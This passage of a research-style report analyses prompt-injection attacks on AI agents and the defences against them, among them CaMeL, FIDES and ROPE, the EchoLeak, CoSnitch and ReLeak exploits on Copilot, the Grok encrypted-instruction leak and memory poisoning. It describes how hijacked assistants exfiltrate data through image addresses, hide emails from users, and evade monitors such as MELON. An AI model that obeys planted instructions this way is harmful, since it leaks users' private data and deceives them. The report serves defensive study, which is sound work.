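The privileged model writes these three lines before any email is opened. The interpreter then fetches the emails, tags them as untrusted and passes them to the quarantined model. That model may well follow the instructions in the white text, but it has no tool for forwarding mail, and its output becomes the value of `summary`. The program has no line that sends mail, and nothing in an email can add one.

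Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having it if the agent can only follow a plan that comes from the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but can't create a new one.

If the user also wants the summary sent to a colleague, Ana, the program needs a fourth line that sends it. The interpreter treats her address as trusted because it comes from the user's request. But the summary comes from twenty emails, and a policy might require that Ana be allowed to read all of them. She probably isn't, so the interpreter prompts the user before sending it. One drawback of the design is that it interrupts the user in this way even when there is no attacker.

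If the user instead asks the assistant to reply to a landlord at the address in his last message, the quarantined model has to extract the address. The Dual LLM pattern would send the reply to whatever address that model returned. CaMeL's interpreter tracks that the address came from an email, and it can prompt the user for approval unless the user already trusts the address.

Willison also points out that the quarantined model has the easier job, so a smaller model might do it on the user's own computer. The company providing the shared, privileged model would then receive the request but none of the emails.

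### FIDES and its labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that builds on decades of work on controlling how information moves through computer systems. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read the data. If z comes from x and y, then

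integrity(z) = trusted if x and y are both trusted, and untrusted otherwise

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and its inputs are trusted. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A developer can require both policies, or relax them for particular tools and inputs. The second policy limits the damage from a hijacking, because the agent can send a private message only to people who were already entitled to read it, but it does not stop the hijacking by itself.

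These rules would soon stop an ordinary agent from working, because one untrusted email in its context would make every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it, which makes the context untrusted. Unlike CaMeL, which completes its plan before the work starts, FIDES can choose each step after the previous one.

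It can also let a small amount of untrusted information through. Suppose a user wants an event added to the calendar if any of the last three emails asks for a meeting. The planning model needs to know whether one does, so it queries the quarantined model, and software restricts the answer to true or false. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. A second query extracts the date and names, which go to the calendar tool without passing through the planning model.

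Costa and colleagues prove that their method can block direct flows of secret data to places an attacker can see. An attacker who can watch the order of the tool calls might still infer something from it. Preventing that too would rule out most of what an agent does after reading a secret.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted in their experiments if at least one attack in the test set used it. A company deploying an agent doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, so it must decide which sources to distrust without that information.

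### What the designs cost on AgentDojo

Researchers usually measure how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office software, travel, banking and Slack. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker might want done. The test pairs user tasks with injection tasks from the same environment and hides the attacker's instructions in data that the agent is likely to read. Software then checks whether the agent completed each task.

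In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded with policy checks on. The researchers reached the zero after removing cases that AgentDojo scored incorrectly or that the policies permitted. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
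|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average across the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the ordinary agent without checks completed 84%. Completion fell most in banking and Slack because more than 40% of their tasks depend on what the data contains, compared with 5% of the office tasks. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, which is nearly what happens in a prompt injection. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o made mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with policy checks grew from 8 points to 16.

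Results for CaMeL vary, and the lowest come from researchers testing it against their own designs. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed fewer tasks when its policy checks were turned on, finishing 18 of 48. That paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many, partly because it lets a program endorse chosen pieces of untrusted data.

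*MetaPermit* (2026) suggests that the policies are not always the cause of lost usefulness. It examined 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL stayed secure but was not useful. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls, often returning the bill or email it had retrieved without acting on it. These runs used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which was not adapted to CaMeL, so they are better evidence that CaMeL is hard to use without such adaptation than that secure designs must fail this often.

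Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and their extension of it with five models and found that the loss of completed tasks tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest with the strongest. The figures for GPT-4o therefore probably overstate what a company would lose with a model from late 2026. But a better model does not remove the difficulty with tasks that consist of following someone else's instructions.

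Designs with two models and explicit plans also need more computation, particularly when an agent operates a screen. An ordinary agent looks at the screen after every click, but a planning model that did this would be exposed to whatever the screen showed. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for situations it might meet, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan went unused. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks.

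### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide whom an assistant may write to and who may read each document. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain these policies. Willison says this makes him nervous, because after two decades in application security he still has trouble with Amazon's cloud permission system.

For a fixed set of tasks, careful policies can block attacks while leaving an agent fairly useful. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares its own enforcement layer with Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls, using policies handwritten for Progent. No attack succeeded against either on AgentDojo. While under attack, both completed nearly 60% of the banking tasks and nearly 90% of the office tasks.

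A general assistant can't have a hand-written policy for every request, so newer designs generate the policy from the request. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) first lists the inputs through which each tool could do harm, such as the recipient of an email or a payment. For each request, a language model is given the request and trusted account facts, but no fetched content, and selects the sources from which each of these values may come, such as the request itself, an authenticated sender whom the user named, or the user's protected records. Ordinary software then allows an action only if each restricted value appears whole in text from an accepted source.

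In the inbox example, the stranger's forwarding address appears only in the stranger's email, so ROPE would block the message however persuasive the wording. If the user had asked the agent to follow Alice's email, a message claiming to be from Alice would count as an accepted source only if it had her authenticated address.

Ma and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, with GPT-4o-mini. ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 46.7% to 36.7%. Three earlier designs, DRIFT, Progent and PFI, completed between 6.7% and 18.3% of tasks. Progent had done well with hand-written policies, so its poor result here suggests that its usefulness depends heavily on who writes the policy, although the tasks and models also differed.

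### Users who approve without reading

When a policy can't settle a question, most of these designs ask the user, and there is good evidence that users answer badly. Claude Code users approve almost every permission request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers in the company's study caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically.

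Even an attentive user may see nothing wrong. Chang and colleagues point out that a review screen may leave out text that the model receives, such as a comment in a web page's code, or may show it in an encoding that the model understands but the user doesn't. Checking an email before approving it by voice is even harder because the user can't look over the draft.

Microsoft researchers reply that secure designs reduce the number of requests. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair. They gave the secure agent no human help, but assumed that someone was there to approve everything the ordinary agent did. Kolluri and colleagues propose a measure that allows for this:

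TCR@k = the share of tasks completed with at most k human approvals per task

With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals. FIDES completed 50.1% without approvals because it needs them only when an action would break a policy. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%. It has the policies in advance and is designed to plan actions that comply with them. It can also have the user endorse a source once. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of each of the ten actions.

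This reply is good on convenience but weaker on security, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person will stop an attack when asked to approve it. Going by Anthropic's figures, people who see fewer requests catch more of the dangerous ones, but even early in a session they missed about five in six. People may spot an unfamiliar email address more easily than a dangerous command, and they seem to look harder at larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Neither point shows that they would catch a well-disguised attack.

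Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same evidence and lets a classifier make most of these decisions. Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests, but notes that it still let some dangerous commands through. He would rather find ways to run agents without any data or tools that could do harm.

### Attacks that remain possible

Even if all these limits work perfectly, the stranger in the inbox example can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A subtler attacker could make it leave out a bank's fraud warning or insert a false phone number for the bank. The interpreter would show the user the result because showing a summary is part of the plan, and the checks on the agent's tools would not stop the user from calling the false number. Ma and colleagues explicitly exclude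 misleading replies from the attacks ROPE defends against.

Replies to strangers are risky for a similar reason. If a user asks the model to answer an attacker's email using other recent messages, the plan legitimately includes reading those messages and writing to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction could make the model encode private details in invisible characters in the draft. The user would see nothing wrong with the text. A fixed plan alone would not block this, but a rule about who may read each message could.

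An attacker can also make a program take one of its existing branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan already contains a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's site. Policies do little to prevent this, because the same click can close a window or delete a file depending on what is under the pointer.

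Agents that are each secure on their own can be insecure when connected. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to search a database of job applicants and one to send messages. The user asked them to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A hostile entry in the database didn't affect the first two agents' plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as its user's request. As a result, the messaging agent planned an email to an outside address and sent the applicants' details there too.

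The agents ran without policies on who could receive what. A rule allowing any address in the user's request would not have helped, because the attacker's address had become part of such a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels.

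A label can also be wrong from the start or disappear over time. Chang and colleagues give the example of an attacker inside a company whose assistant trusts all internal email. They also describe an assistant that saves hostile instructions to its long-term memory. When the assistant retrieves them in a later conversation, they may appear to be trusted guidance, although a stranger wrote them. To prevent this, the software has to control what the assistant can save and keep the untrusted label on it for as long as it is stored.

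## What a planted instruction can reach when platforms are connected

When many platforms share one model, a planted instruction may reach more private data and work in more products, which could make users less safe. Sharing a model could also make them safer, because a company that learns of a flaw can repair it for everyone at once. Security researchers have described several attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants and on Grok, xAI's chatbot, in enough detail to compare the two effects.

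The four attacks in the table were demonstrations by security firms. None of the firms that attacked Copilot knows of any criminal use of the flaws it found.

| Attack | Where the text entered | What the assistant could read | How data could leave | Reported and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Work mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats | The address of an image | Reported January 2025, fixed May 2025 |
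| CoSnitch, on Copilot Personal | A link or a web page | Connected mail, files and calendar, earlier chats and stored memories | Copilot's tool for opening web pages | Reported December 2025, fixed 18 August 2026 |
| Encrypted instructions, on Grok | A web page | The user's chat history | A request to the attacker's address | Reported June 2026, still working on 19 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Work mail, chats and files | The address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code | Fixed 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

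### How EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how his team at Aim Labs built the attack. The attacker only had to send an email. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything.

When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the user's mail, files and chats and loads into its context only the passages that look relevant, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The hostile email therefore did nothing until the user asked about a related subject. Search systems of this kind often represent each passage as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then fetch the passages nearest the question. A short email on one subject would be close to few questions. Ravia's team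 assumed that Copilot's search worked roughly this way and wrote a long email covering many ordinary workplace subjects, which Copilot retrieved for a variety of questions.

Once the email was in the context, Copilot could follow its instructions using everything else there, including the conversation so far and any internal documents Copilot had fetched. The instructions directed Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could find into the address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the information to the attacker's server.

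Microsoft had put defences at several points along this path. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the email never mentioned AI and read like advice to an employee. Software removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would itself fetch outside addresses. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the user, so the email also contained an instruction never to refer to it.

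Multiplying the failure rates of four separate defences would have made this attack look extremely unlikely. But Ravia's team could work on one defence at a time, and two of the four were fixed rules about links and addresses. Once the researchers found a gap in such a rule, it stayed open on every attempt. A rough formula for the risk to one user is

P(leak) = P(email retrieved) × P(model obeys, once retrieved) × P(data gets out, once the model obeys)

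The first two factors vary with the user's question and the rest of the context. The third is usually close to 0 or 1 and is the same for everyone who uses the product. Suppose an attacker sends the email to 10,000 people, one in 20 asks a question that retrieves it, and the model follows its instructions half the time. About 250 people lose data while the route out is open, and none do after Microsoft closes it.

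Ravia calls the central fault a "scope violation", in which an email from outside an organisation makes the model use the organisation's internal data. David C's rule would have prevented this by reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule would also have stopped Copilot from doing some useful work, such as answering a client's email with figures from an internal price list.

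SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft runs the servers, so its statement is better evidence than an outside firm's, though an attack that looks like an employee's ordinary question would be hard to find in any log. Aim Labs develops protection against attacks of this kind and stands to gain if people believe existing safeguards can't stop them. Microsoft patched the flaw, so its existence is not in doubt.

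Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes what they call the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Apart from needing no click, the exploit followed a pattern Willison (2025) had already seen in a dozen products, where attackers' instructions put private data into a web address.

### The same assistant a year later

After Aim Labs became part of Cato Networks, the team went back to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on it in *ReLeak*. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), all three again began with an email that stayed in the inbox until an ordinary request retrieved it. They differed in how the data left. One used the address of an image, as EchoLeak had, and another used a link to a saved file. The third used code, which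 sent data out of the environment where Copilot runs code, even though Microsoft's documentation described that environment as closed to outbound traffic.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports the team's conclusion that "too little progress has been made". That seems a fair comment on this product's design, since a stranger's email could still enter the same context as confidential files and influence what Copilot did with them. It is less informative about how often such an email would succeed. The three working routes show that a skilled team could find a way in, but not how much longer the search took than in 2025.

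### When the attacker's text arrives as the user's own request

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, a separate product from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that companies use. People can connect Copilot Personal to other services, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. The attack began when a user clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. The link filled in a request written by the attacker and ran it without waiting for the user to press Enter. The request kept running even if the user closed the tab immediately.

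Copilot could then search the connected accounts, put what it found into a web address and open that address with its normal tool for reading pages. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The researchers had repeatedly asked Copilot why such an attack was impossible, and learned from its answers about the feature that ran requests automatically.

This case is hard for defences that trust the user's request. OpenAI's chain of command would not have helped, because the attacker's words arrived as a user message. CaMeL would have built its plan from those words, and ROPE would have accepted the attacker's address because it appeared in the request. A rule about who may read each piece of data, like the one in FIDES, could still have blocked the transfer, because the attacker had no right to read the user's mail, no matter who requested the transfer.

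Other assistants have had similar trouble verifying who made a request. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that any other extension in the browser could forge the click that starts one of the nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The extension could thereby make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. In June 2026, The Next Web described SearchLeak, in which one click on a genuine Microsoft link could expose mail, calendar entries and indexed files through Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature.

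Accepting a forged click or letting a link submit its own text is an ordinary software fault, but the damage depends on what the assistant can reach. The same faults in a chatbot with no connected accounts would have let an attacker do little more than produce odd replies.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks Grok to summarise a web page and Grok sends the user's chat history to a stranger. The page contains encrypted instructions and what Grok needs to decrypt them. Filters that screen incoming text cannot read the instructions because they do not run programs, but Grok can run code and decrypts them as part of the task.

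The decrypted text then reached the model as the output of its own code. Adversa AI thinks the model trusted this output more than it would have trusted the page, which would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a passage by cues other than its label. FIDES would avoid this problem because the text would keep its untrusted label after decryption. Adversa AI recommends this kind of check, in which software controls any tool call whose contents derive from fetched or decrypted material.

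The firm also tried the technique on Gemini, but in that test the user supplied the encrypted text to get content that Gemini normally refuses to produce. The test was therefore a jailbreak and doesn't show whether a web page could steal a Gemini user's data. The technique's success rate on Gemini fell sharply between June and August, although some attempts still worked. xAI did not fix the flaw in Grok during that period.

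### How often an attack on one model works on another

In these cases one assistant had access to many kinds of data. In the other form of sharing, outside companies build their products on the same model, and an attack developed in one product might also work in the rest.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the mailbox, so blocking outbound data would not prevent this attack.

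The researchers then took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them on all 13, plus two models from outside the competition. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B.

An attack's chance of working on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on nearly all the others, but only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong training, an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions,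 and that other models share this weakness.

A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and the models treated the planted text as if it came from whoever ran the system.

A successful attack does not work every time, even on the same model. When researchers repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had already beaten, at least half succeeded again. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 did about as well on competitors' models. Using several providers to avoid a single point of failure would therefore give a company little protection against the best attacks, though more against ordinary ones. The company could easily end up worse off if some of the models it added were much weaker than its original one.

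These rates probably overstate what a real attacker could expect. Participants saw the conversation before they wrote the attack and knew which action they needed the agent to take. They could also adapt a trick that had worked on one model to another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. The figure for Opus 4.5 rests on only 44 attacks. Still, an attacker could test an email on a publicly available model, then send it to people whose assistants run on a different one.

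### Memory carries an instruction into later sessions

In the CoSnitch research, a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden instructions, and Copilot saved an instruction from the page to the memory it uses in later conversations. The user saw a normal summary. Varonis used a planted memory to make Copilot tell a user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

Changing the password did not remove the memory, because the attacker had never used the password. Signing out everywhere or setting up the device again did not help either. Users had to find and delete the entry in Copilot's settings, which most never do, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

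Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, had a similar weakness. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack on it that combined a stored instruction with data theft. Microsoft has since patched the weakness.

Memory changes the arithmetic of repeated tries, because an attacker who succeeds once gets further chances without sending anything more. Let p be the probability that the assistant saves the instruction, and q the probability that it acts on the saved instruction in any later session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of harm within n sessions is

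p × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

If q is 10%, the assistant resists the instruction in nine sessions out of ten. Over 50 sessions, the chance that it follows the instruction at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, so almost every successfully planted instruction would eventually do harm. Preventing the instruction from being saved would therefore prevent much more harm than making the model slightly better at ignoring it afterwards.

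Stored memory can also defeat limits that apply to a single session. Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to read untrusted pages in one session and to use private data and send messages in another. If the agent keeps a memory from the first session, the untrusted text is also present in the second.

A patch that stops web pages from writing to memory protects users from new planted instructions but may leave old ones in place, so someone who visited a hostile page the week before could still have one stored. To remove it, the company would have to search stored memories, and a well-written instruction might look just like a preference the user had asked the model to remember.

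### What one repair can cover

These cases clearly support the argument that sharing concentrates the defence. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft patched CoSnitch on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. The EchoLeak patch also needed no action from customers. By contrast, a flaw in software that people install themselves can stay open for years on machines whose owners never update it.

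The repairs were slow, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the EchoLeak report to January 2025 and the finished patch to May, about four months later. CoSnitch took about eight months to patch. The Grok flaw was still open when Adversa AI last tested it, at least seven weeks after the report. Varonis published its details on the day of the patch. Adversa AI published a description to help others prepare defences, but left out the working attack text.

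Each repair also applied only to the product in which it was made, even when other products used the same model. In EchoLeak the model was OpenAI's GPT-4, but the gaps in the rules about links and images were in Microsoft's software. Closing them did nothing for other products built on GPT-4, which had their own rules about links or perhaps none. Copilot itself was not fully protected either, since data leaked through an image address again in 2026.

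Fixing the model itself protects every product that moves to the new version, but only partly. In Dziemian and colleagues' transfer test, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is biased toward the newer model, because the collection included attacks written against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none written against Gemini 3 Pro.

The difference between versions matters if a product sends some requests to an older model, perhaps to save money or because a safeguard has flagged the request. If a product used these two Gemini models and sent 10% of its requests to the older one, the average success rate for this set of attacks would be 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 16%, or about 19%, which is only slightly worse than using the newer model alone. But an attacker who learned what triggers the switch could include it in the hostile text and reach the older model every time,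 a risk that testing only the newer model would not reveal.

On this evidence, sharing helps the defender most with faults in ordinary software, where one fix can completely close a route of attack for every user of a product. It helps less with a model's tendency to follow planted text. Providers can reduce that tendency for many products at once, but the strongest attacks also work across models and companies. A shared model with strong defences is probably still safer for most developers than a weaker one of their own, provided they limit what a successful attack can reach.

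### Who can prevent which part of an attack

Different companies often train the model and build the product, and neither chooses which accounts a user connects, so they have different options for limiting what a planted instruction can reach.

| Party | What it controls | What it could do about these attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, such as OpenAI for GPT-4 | The model's training | Make the model less likely to follow planted text |
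| Platform, such as Microsoft for Copilot | The context, tools, links, images and memory | Close routes out, restrict what enters memory and check who made a request |
| Connected service, such as Gmail | The permissions that other companies can request | Offer narrower access |
| Customer | Which services to connect and which settings to use | Disconnect accounts and delete suspicious memories |

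Microsoft, as the platform, had the most power to stop EchoLeak. Better training by OpenAI might have made GPT-4 ignore the email, but Microsoft decided that a stranger's email and confidential files could share a context, and its software let the image address through. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knew, no administrator setting or user caution could have prevented the attack, short of not using Copilot.

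Customers could limit what CoSnitch exposed by connecting fewer services to Copilot. If someone had not connected Gmail, Copilot could not search their Gmail messages. Varonis, which sells data-security software, advises companies to remove connections they do not need and to monitor Copilot as they would an employee with broad access to data. It also advises users to be careful with links that open AI tools, but that is hard to do when the link leads to Microsoft's real site and the request runs as soon as the page loads.

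The user had authorised Copilot to read their Gmail mailbox, and Copilot presented valid credentials, so Google could not distinguish the attacker's search from the user's. Varonis points out that neither Gmail nor the authorisation system had failed, yet a fault in Microsoft's product exposed mail stored by Google. Each new connection makes a mailbox depend on the security of another company's assistant.

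A company that is both provider and platform, as xAI is with Grok, can both retrain the model and restrict its tools. A small developer who rents a model through an API can only restrict the tools. The developer's app gets whatever resistance to planted instructions the provider has trained into the model, but not the filters and image rules the provider has built for its own chatbot, unless the provider offers them separately.

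The parties also need to hear about attacks before they can respond to them. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI. This limits the spread of working attacks, but it also means that OpenAI would not receive an attack that broke Claude Opus 4.5 unless someone had also submitted it against an OpenAI model. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 usually had a good chance of working on OpenAI's models too.

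## Whether trained defences hold against attackers who adapt

In November 2025 Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection while operating a computer through the screen. Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that revises its attacks as it goes, had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that no attack succeeded when the model used extended thinking, which means reasoning at length before acting.

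Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports that this attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking on 28% of single attempts, and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Opus 4.5 had not changed, so the earlier result of zero mostly reflected the limits of the first attacker.

### How researchers test a defence

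The easiest test is to run a fixed set of known attacks and count how many succeed. Anyone can repeat it, and it compares models on equal terms. But the attacks were written to beat other systems, and the defender may have trained on similar ones. Adaptive tests let the attacker respond to the defence. Competitions do this with human attackers, who try ideas that automated tools miss.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that only tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence can support a claim of security. Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Researchers protecting image classifiers from doctored pictures learned the same lesson after simple variants of known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language-model defences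 are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago, because most use old lists of attacks or a general-purpose attack program with a small computing budget.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and the others against prompt injection. All the attacks followed the same loop: propose some texts, score them against the defended model, and use the best to produce the next batch.

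The team ran this loop in four ways. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model wrote the attacks and was trained on their scores. The search version kept a pool of promising texts and had a language model mutate them. A third version used the target's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change, though the researchers found this unreliable for text. The fourth was a competition among more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they expected to work best.

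| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate data from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the fetched text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised text to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
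| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

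Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmark its designers had used.

Attackers can exploit the design of MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the fetched text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that tells the model to behave innocently whenever it has been asked for a summary. Even when the search was given no information about the design, it often found texts that happened to work only in the first run.

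Classifiers failed because, as OpenAI says, the best attacks read like ordinary office messages. One attack was a note about a policy of deleting a certain file after every calendar change. A classifier strict enough to block such a note would also block a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

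These attackers had large computing budgets, and the search attack received the classifier's confidence score after each try. A stranger sending email would have neither advantage. But the stranger can practise first, because only one of the four classifiers, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary, and anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant and test hostile emails on it.

The results count most heavily against training on attacks collected in advance. Image classifiers gained meaningful protection only from training that kept generating new attacks against the current model. OpenAI trains in roughly this way, using an attacking model that revises each injection against the latest version of the defender. The failure of the twelve defences therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's method fails, but it does mean the method needs to be tested just as hard. It also isn't evidence against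 designs such as CaMeL, which limit what a hijacked agent can do, because none of the twelve defences works that way.

People were still stronger attackers than the automated search. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people tried and only one needed to succeed, but real attackers can also be numerous.

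### The public competition

Dziemian and colleagues' transfer results come from a competition that Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The competition also measured how hard each model was to attack successfully. Over three weeks, participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

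Dziemian and colleagues report attack success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Participants saw only invented names for the models, so they could not pick an easy target by reputation.

Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though their success rate against it was only 0.5%. This took them about 12,000 attempts. Successes against every model also came at a roughly steady pace. If each model had only a few flaws, the pace should have dropped as participants used them up.

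The percentages could be too low or too high. The total included attempts that participants were only trying out and never submitted for judging, which lowers the rate. But participants also had inside knowledge that a real attacker would lack, and the organisers asked companies to switch off their filters, so the figures describe models without the outer protections that many products have.

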